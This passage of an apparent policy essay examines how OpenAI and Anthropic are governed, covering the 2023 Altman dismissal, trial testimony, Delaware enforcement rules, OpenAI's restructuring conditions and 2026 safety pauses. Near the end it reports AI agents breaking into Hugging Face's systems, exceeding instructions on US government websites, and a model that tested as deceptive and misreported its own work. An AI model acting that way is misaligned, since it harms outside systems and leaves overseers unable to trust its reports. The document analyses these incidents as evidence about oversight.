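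OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODAloop, 2024), so readers of the summary cannot check which examples the lawyers considered or how they separated a loss of trust from a concern about safety. The committee also belonged to the board of a company that had already rehired Altman, so it had a reason to prefer a conclusion that would settle the matter. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, though he said he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

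### What former directors said under oath

The most detailed evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

Toner testified that "no one single cause" led to the dismissal, according to CBS News. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that she had, for example, learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board had been extremely concerned about hearing nothing in advance.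 Zilis has close ties to Musk, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She attributed "repeated crisis events" to Altman's behaviour. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

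Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, because it "didn't occur" to him. He testified that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. He also called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

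Murati testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she had wanted him back in November 2023 because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and she did not trust the board's process.

Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

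These witnesses agree on the main complaint, but their accounts are not fully independent, since much of what Murati knew reached the board through Sutskever. Some also have interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever both later founded companies that could compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he would have lost money if his testimony had badly damaged the company.

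The order of events, the employees' letter and the board's legal power to dismiss Altman are well established. Four other matters remain in dispute.

| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no, or reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Did Altman mislead the directors? | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever described dishonesty | Altman denies it, and Sutskever left much of his memo unchecked |
| Did OpenAI release GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review? | Musk's lawyer said so at the trial | Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, does not know |
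| Did concern about safety prompt the dismissal? | Press reports at the time said it played a part, and McCauley linked oversight to safety | WilmerHale found that it did not |
| Did employees sign to protect their shares? | They had a share sale pending | At least some signed for other reasons |

The dispute about safety is partly about what counts as a safety concern. A board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot tell whether the products are safe, even if no particular product worries it. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, made a similar point at the trial. He testified that if Altman had released a model without a review and falsely said that it needed none, the board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. WilmerHale's finding rules out a dispute over a specific dangerous model more clearly than it rules out this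 broader worry.

### Why the ruling did not hold

Blair and Stout's theory relies on the firm-specific investments that a researcher loses if she leaves by herself. But if nearly all of her colleagues join the same new employer, she keeps her team. Microsoft made this possible by offering to hire all of OpenAI's employees.

Invented numbers show why a threat to leave together is so much stronger. Suppose an employee values her position as follows:

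| Her choice | If all her colleagues stay | If all her colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at OpenAI | 10 | 2 |
| Go to Microsoft | 6 | 8 |

An employee prefers to stay if her colleagues stay and to leave if they leave. If the values of staying and leaving change steadily with the number who leave, she is better off leaving once she expects more than 40% of her colleagues to go. By Monday she could see that 91% had signed the letter threatening to leave, so even someone who had agreed with the dismissal would have had a reason to join them. Everyone would still have been better off if the whole team had stayed, so the employees had good reason to hope that the board would give in before they had to carry out their threat.

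OpenAI's board did not try to mediate among stakeholders, so the employees' refusal to accept its decision is weaker evidence against the idea of a mediating board than it may seem. The board's duty was to the mission, and neither the employees nor Microsoft had agreed to let its independent directors settle their disputes. Blair would expect people to resist a mediator they had no part in choosing. Still, Microsoft could have made the same offer even if everyone had accepted the board as fair. Fewer employees might then have signed, but leaving would have been no harder for them.

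### Money or survival

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees and Microsoft acted as superstakeholders and forced a weak board to give way to profit. The pending share sale and the pressure from investors fit this account. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that his company was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control.

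But it is unclear from the letter why people signed it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. According to the Observer, Sutskever said he had changed sides because he believed the company would be destroyed. He also testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares. People rarely admit under oath to acting for money, so these statements are not conclusive. Campbell's is more persuasive because she later left the company, seeing no role there for the safety work she wanted to do.

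Investors also gained less formal power than an outright victory would have given them. The nonprofit kept control of the company, and Microsoft received only a nonvoting observer's seat on the board. But investors' informal power clearly grew after the crisis, because any later director considering dismissing Altman would remember what had happened to Toner and McCauley.

If the board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, his return was first of all a victory for a chief executive over the directors meant to oversee him. It was a victory for profit only to the extent that he then used his freedom to put profit first. Campbell testified that the company became more focused on products during her years there, and that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI dissolved both of its long-term safety teams in 2024. These changes are consistent with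 a victory for profit, but the company had begun to move towards products before the crisis.

### Directors who went too far, or too fast

Fried and Reiter read the same events as a warning about guardians with too much power. The directors came close to wiping out the investors, and one director was prepared to defend the company's destruction as consistent with the mission. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety: "perhaps they just did not like him".

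The dismissal came close to harming investors, but there is little sign of lasting harm, since Thrive bought shares at a much higher price three months later. It is also unclear whether the dismissal drove out the researchers who cared most about safety. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. Murati said that her problems with Altman continued after his return, so she might well have left even if the board had never acted.

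Relations among the directors had been poor before the dismissal. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. A month later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman. This history makes it harder to present the directors as a united group defending safety, and personal grievances on several sides may have played a part.

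A simpler explanation is that four inexperienced people made a hasty decision and explained it badly. WilmerHale's findings and the testimony of Sutskever and Murati all support this. The directors did not warn Microsoft in time to win its support, and they gave employees no evidence that might have outweighed their loyalty to Altman. Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way". The directors would probably have anticipated the staff's reaction if they had spent a few weeks talking to senior managers first.

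### Telling the explanations apart

Investors had no vote with which to remove the directors. The directors do not appear to have acted to stop a particular dangerous model. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, as he acknowledged in a podcast remark quoted by California Insider, but he said that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own.

The claims that guardians are too weak and that they do too much are compatible here, because the directors had enough power to start a crisis but not enough to see it through. Fried and Reiter's critics and supporters can both cite these five days, and they disagree mainly about whether to give guardians less power or more practical support.

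The employees' motives are harder to separate, because greed, loyalty to Altman and fear that the company would collapse would all have led people to sign the letter. Comparing the signing rates of employees with many shares and those with few could help, but only 70 people did not sign. If more than 70 employees had little to gain from the share sale, some of them must have signed for another reason, though this would not show how much money mattered to the others.

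It is also impossible to tell from the evidence whether a better process would have saved the decision. The directors explained their decision badly and faced an offer to hire OpenAI's whole workforce in the same weekend, so nobody can say which defeated them. A slower process would have given them time to check the memo and prepare Microsoft, but it would also have given Altman time to organise the support he found within three days.

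## Who can make a board honour the mission?

OpenAI's directors lost in November 2023 even though the law was on their side. A board could also fail less visibly, with its members keeping their seats but neglecting the mission a little more each year. They would have no reason to correct themselves, so someone outside the board would have to sue them. Anthropic and OpenAI differ greatly in who could do that.

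### Two per cent, or two million dollars

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, they must own at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

For a company as large as Anthropic, the two thresholds are far apart. The Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, and 2% of that is $35 billion. One of the seven founders, with about 1.4% of the company, could not reach 2% alone. But $2 million is about 24,000 shares at the $83 offer price, and fewer at a higher price. Shareholders can pool their holdings, so about 2,400 people with ten shares each could sue together.

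OpenAI is still private, so the 2% rule applies there. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. At that value, anyone suing would have needed $10 billion of shares. The foundation and Microsoft have far more than that, but most employees would need to join with many other shareholders.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not sue by itself to enforce the directors' balancing duty, because it owns a single share with no claim on profits. It can remove the four directors it elects, but to challenge the other three in court, it would need ordinary shareholders to join it.

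Until 2020 the threshold applied only to derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, as Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) shows. It now covers all suits over the balancing duty, so a small shareholder cannot avoid it by suing in her own name. In a derivative suit, the shareholders must also have owned shares when the board made the decision, so a campaign group can't wait for a reckless release and buy its 24,000 shares afterwards.

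### What such a suit could obtain

Section 367 lists no remedies. A court could in principle block a planned transaction, declare that the directors breached their duty, or order them to decide again with proper information. Damages are much less likely, because a charter can rule them out when the directors had no conflict of interest.

A plaintiff may also be unable to show a loss. A board that neglects the public to increase profits has made the company richer, at least for a while, so the directors would have nothing to repay. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings would have little reason to take the case.

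Suppose some Anthropic shareholders think the board released a model after two weeks of testing when the model needed two months. A briefing that summarised the test results would probably be enough to show the directors were informed. The directors' own shares would not normally count as a conflict of interest. The shareholders would then have to argue that no person of sound judgment could have approved the release, and experts on AI risk disagree so much that the company could easily find one who would have approved it. The court in *Drakes Landing* required even less of directors.

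Shareholders who think the board gives up too much profit can sue under the same section. They have more money at stake and are probably more likely to sue, but courts would give the board the same deference.

### The duty to monitor

Delaware courts are a little stricter with directors who make no effort to monitor the company. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, shareholders sued the directors of a health care company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. It also warned that a claim against directors for failing to do this was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

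For years shareholders nearly always lost such cases early. Then in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let *Marchand v. Barnhill* proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The company made only ice cream, so the court considered food safety "mission critical" and held that the directors had to make some effort to monitor it.

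Anthropic and OpenAI also depend on one kind of product, so a court could well treat the safety of their models in the same way. The oversight duty has two advantages over the balancing duty. The section 367 threshold probably does not apply to a complaint about oversight, so the owner of a single share could sue. Delaware also treats a failure to monitor as disloyalty, so a charter cannot protect the directors from damages.

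But the duty is easy to satisfy. Both companies have a safety committee, so shareholders would have to prove that the directors knowingly ignored warnings. A board that hears about a danger, discusses it and releases the model anyway has done its monitoring. Courts have also been much more willing to apply the duty to breaches of law than to ordinary business risks. The duty will matter more as states pass safety laws like the one in Illinois, because a board would then have to monitor compliance with specific legal requirements.

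### OpenAI's first plan

Regulators can also act for the public at OpenAI, because a nonprofit controls it. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit corporation, and Delaware News notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there. These roles gave both officials a say when OpenAI wanted to reorganise.

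Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review in October 2024 after news of OpenAI's restructuring plan came out. OpenAI described the plan publicly that December. A new public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have kept shares in the company but no control over it. The nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

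On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions". It sent this reply in mid-May, after announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Delaware News attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This comes from a press release by one of them, but it is plausible because either could have sued to stop the plan. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against such a takeover.

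The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first plan and the result.

| | 2019 to 2025 | First plan, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
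|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can veto on safety |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | $130 billion, or 26%, plus a warrant |
| Control of artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved, apart from the safety veto |
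| Attorneys general's oversight | Of the business, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the business | Of the nonprofit's powers and 20 conditions |

The nonprofit clearly did better than it would have under the first plan, but it is doubtful that it did better than under the old structure. It gave up day-to-day authority over the business and its right to any profits above the investors' cap. In return it received a much larger stake and a warrant, which is a right to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot value the exchange. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the foundation for favouring speed when the public might need caution.

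### The conditions and the foundation's board

The agreement with the California Attorney General includes the safety veto and the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety issues, and it also protects the foundation's control of the company. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or, with narrow exceptions, issue other shares with voting rights over directors. It must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than the PBC statute requires. Most of its directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who counts as independent.

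OpenAI also had to publish its 2018 charter as the principles by which it will carry out its mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. According to Not For Private Gain, this promise is not legally binding because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

The foundation's power comes from a class of stock called Class N (at Anthropic, Class N is the name for shares without a general vote). Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, and so can shareholders with two-thirds of the votes, though shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other votes would be needed to pass it. Even if the shareholders succeeded,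 the foundation would choose the replacement.

The foundation's position is stronger on paper than that of Anthropic's trust, which elects only four of seven directors, but the foundation's directors would mostly be overseeing themselves. When the company restructured, everyone on the foundation's board except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, so a director who wanted to punish the company for neglecting the mission would often have had to vote on her own removal. The agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer helps give that training.

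Not For Private Gain warns that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's control means very little and would mostly serve to protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Sam Altman is an obvious counterexample, though it was soon reversed.

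Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. OpenAI met the deadline about a month early by appointing Paul Christiano in September 2026. The California agreement calls for a "current" foundation director to serve only on the foundation's board. Read strictly, that could mean someone who was already on that board in 2025, but Christiano's appointment achieves the purpose at least as well because he comes from outside. The two directors who serve only on the foundation's board can ask awkward questions and warn the attorneys general, but they cannot outvote the directors who serve on both boards.

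### How the attorneys general can enforce the conditions

California set its conditions in a signed agreement. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing. Delaware attached its conditions to a formal statement that it did not object to the restructuring. *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* reports that both states reserved the right to go to court.

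A judge can easily check some of the conditions, such as whether the company published its annual report or whether Kolter has joined the wrong board. The attorneys general can also sue the foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the mission, for example if they keep company directors who undermine it or allow the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such a breach would be much harder to prove, because courts generally defer to nonprofit directors who act in good faith, just as they do to business directors.

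An attorney general also has to know that something is wrong. The company's senior managers must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and the foundation's board members must be available twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count until it includes all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the foundation's expense. No comparable requirements apply to the release of a model. Not For Private Gain therefore recommends that the attorneys general demand records, written at the time, of how the safety committee reached its important decisions.

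The duty to give notice of a move also suggests a conflict of interest for the state. The agreement opens with praise for the jobs and taxes that OpenAI brings to California, and its first condition is that the headquarters stay there, subject to the boards' other duties. An official who wants to keep a large employer may hesitate to sue it. Jesse Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could agree to that without asking anyone else.

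Members of the public are not parties to the agreement and have no evident right to enforce it. California does allow a private person, called a relator, to sue over a charity with the attorney general's permission. Musk applied for this status, and the attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). He had to pursue OpenAI in his own name.

### Musk v. OpenAI

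Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in federal court in August 2024, before either version of the restructuring was public. He argued that his dealings with Altman and Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust, that they broke it by turning OpenAI into a commercial business, and that they unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he wanted the damages to go to a charitable trust and the court to unwind the for-profit structure.

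On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI because it found that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI therefore argued that the alleged harm occurred before August 2021 for the trust claim and before August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim, according to The American Bazaar. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

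The verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed a charitable trust. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date the time limit ran out is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

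Time limits are a particular problem when a company drifts from its mission gradually. In 2020 Musk could have pointed to the new for-profit company, but OpenAI would have answered that the nonprofit still controlled it and that investors' profits were capped. By 2024 he had much more to complain about, but the jury decided he had waited too long. Anyone who sues over gradual drift may have too little evidence until the deadline has passed. The 2025 agreement partly solves this for California, because each broken condition would be a new breach with its own date.

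Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public, because he owned a competing AI company and would have gained from OpenAI's defeat even if the damages went to charity. But few disinterested people could afford such a case, and the trial produced the sworn testimony about 2023.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement

Anthropic is not controlled by a charity, so no attorney general has the same authority over it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace the directors it elects, which is quicker than a lawsuit. If the trustees stop caring about the mission, only Anthropic and its larger long-term shareholders are known to be able to enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues do not say how large a stake the shareholders need or how long they must have held it, and they mention no role for a public official.

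Neither Anthropic nor its shareholders are well placed to defend the public. Anthropic would act through its board, where the trust elects the majority, or through its managers, whom the trust is supposed to restrain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* pointed out that the shareholders have little reason to sue trustees who are too lax. Even a willing shareholder would struggle to prove a breach, because the trust's purpose is so broad that nearly any choice of directors could satisfy it.

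Anthropic could fix part of this by adding a university, a charity or a public official to the list of those who may enforce the trust agreement. Delaware's law on purpose trusts lets the agreement name its enforcers, and under the rules that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees and the shareholders can amend the agreement together. The new enforcer would be an outsider with no financial stake in the company, but if it had broad powers, it could also become another guardian who answers to nobody.

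### Should courts stay out?

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has an outside enforcer that owns no shares in the company and has a legal duty to the public. On this point its structure is better than Anthropic's, even though its boards overlap more. The enforcer also partly answers Adolf Berle's 1932 objection that nobody could hold managers to a duty towards the public, to which Anthropic has no comparable answer.

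Blair and Stout would not see the weakness of shareholder suits as a fault, because in their theory a board can settle disputes only if its decisions are close to final. If a supplier or a group of employees could ask a judge to reconsider every division of computing time or bonuses, they would keep fighting after the board had ruled. The theory therefore favours the judicial deference to boards that makes a PBC's balancing duty so hard to enforce.

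This reasoning does not apply to people outside the company, who never accepted the board as a mediator. An attorney general who sued only over safety would not interfere with the board's other decisions, so a board could still mediate under that kind of supervision. The OpenAI agreement is broader because it also gives California advance notice of a sale of the company, which matters greatly to investors. If the state used that notice to bargain over the terms, the board would have to satisfy another powerful party, one that could sue it.

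## What the companies' decisions show so far

Because courts have so little to enforce, the best evidence about these structures is how the companies behave when caution means giving something up. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up business or time for reasons of safety or principle. The companies announced these decisions through executives or in statements, without crediting a mission guardian.

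| Decision in 2026 | What the company gave up | Who announced or explained it | Known part played by a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other government business | Dario Amodei | None |
| OpenAI pauses training, July and September | Time on its most advanced models | The company | None |
| OpenAI calls off GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October | Its head of safety systems | None |
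| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks | Dario Amodei | None |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused to drop them. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

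The contract was a small loss, since by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in nearly that much every day. The label was a bigger threat because it could also drive away customers among defence contractors. A public stand like this can attract recruits and other customers, so the net loss is uncertain, but Anthropic could not have counted on those gains when it refused.

The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to lose money over a principle. It is much weaker evidence for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees did not yet have a majority on the board. The dispute also concerned what one customer could do with a model, and holding a profitable model back from every customer would be a harder test.

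### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need in order to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

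Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote only that "we" had decided on the delay, without mentioning the board or the trust. The trust's directors probably could not have forced a delay on unwilling founders anyway, since one of their four seats was still empty in late October.

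Some readers of the post doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of their training, which would make the delay routine. Another replied that an employee would expose the company if it were pretending. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but METR's evaluators inside the company may be able to.

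Even a genuine delay may do little to slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run while its research continues.

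As a second, experimental measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects either version to matter more than the pretraining delay if it stays in force as AI takes over more of AI research.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
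|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days and a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126. The delays are limited because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. These figures do not independently confirm Lifland's, since they come from the AI Futures Project's own model.

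Counting days of delay leaves out much of what Anthropic said it wanted. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, so six weeks of security work could be very useful even if dangerous capabilities were barely delayed.

### The trust's commentary

Anthropic's Public Benefit Report of October 2026 ends with a commentary from the trust. It came out a month before Amodei announced the training delay, so it cannot show whether the trustees influenced that decision. Approval after the fact would not be evidence that the trustees had changed what the company did, either. To provide such evidence, they would have to identify a decision and explain what managers had planned before the trustees or their directors intervened.

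The trust may also have an effect without intervening. Executives who want to be cautious have less to fear from investors if investors cannot choose most of the directors. But since the company went public, the founders' votes have given them much of the same protection, and even an ordinary board would have had the legal right to delay a model for more safety work. Clearer evidence would be a case in which the trust's directors stopped founders who wanted to go ahead, but no such case is known.

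### OpenAI's pauses and its committee

OpenAI halted training in July 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company was still holding back its frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI halted training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

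A few days later OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. In tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and reporting honestly to the user. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so the cancellation delayed an improved model by some weeks.

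OpenAI delayed a model because of security concerns, which is the kind of decision the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee exists to make. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Stanciuc and Beaumont, 2026) does not mention the committee, and OpenAI's managers appear to have made the decision themselves.

The committee is not known to have halted a release. When Fortune reported on the committee in November 2025, its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice, which is a weaker power than halting a release. Judging what those requests achieved would require knowing how long the company waited and whether it would have waited anyway.

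The committee also allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated it as the company's first model with "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards. The committee may have asked for some of these safeguards, so the release does not prove that the committee did nothing.

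A committee that never issues a veto could still be powerful, because managers who expect a refusal may withdraw a model before the committee meets. Blair similarly expects most disputes to end before they reach the board. But the public record would look the same if managers ignored the committee and acted for their own reasons. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little.

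OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to control their agents, and Beaumont notes that the company announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before industry executives were due to meet Trump. OpenAI's staff were also pressing it, and Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In 2023 employees had used their numbers to reverse a decision by the board charged with protecting the mission. The petition suggests that employees who own shares do not always push a company towards profit, although the superstakeholder argument implies that they would.

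The public record is also selective. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company has much more reason to announce that it held back a model than to reveal that it released one despite a warning.

### Companies without guardians

If mission guardians make companies more careful, Anthropic and OpenAI should act more carefully than Google, Meta and xAI. One way to compare all five is by when they first published a safety framework, which describes the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All five signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish such a framework. A second measure could be how often their AI agents cheat on tasks, if one tester gave all five companies' agents the same tasks.

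| Company | Mission guardian | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 |
| Google | No | May 2024 |
| Meta | No | February 2025 |
| xAI | No | February 2025, as a draft |

The companies with guardians were the first to publish safety frameworks, but the guardians may have had little to do with it. Anthropic published its framework before the trust had elected any directors. OpenAI published its framework a month after its independent directors had lost their fight with Sam Altman. Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to set up a guardian and to write a framework, so the two would tend to appear together even if guardians had no effect.

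Cheating rates would be just as hard to interpret, because a model's training and capability probably affect its behaviour far more than who elects the company's directors. With only two companies in one group and three in the other, no statistical method could separate these causes. California has also required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so comparing who publishes them will be even less informative about what companies choose to do.

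### If rivals take the business

The public might gain very little from a guardian stopping a dangerous model if a competitor released a similar one a month later and took the customers. The Pentagon dispute followed this pattern. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. Altman said the agreement contained similar limits. If it did, Anthropic's stand may have influenced the terms, but Anthropic still lost the work.

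Anthropic has itself used the competition argument. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its October prospectus, the company ruled out slowing down on its own and warned investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve AI. A month later it did slow down on its own, though only by a few weeks.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the case for acting anyway on what it calls a "Race to the Top": if one company shows that a safety practice is workable, others may copy it. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. Amodei also argues that publishing safety methods and risk analyses helps other developers and improves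 public oversight.

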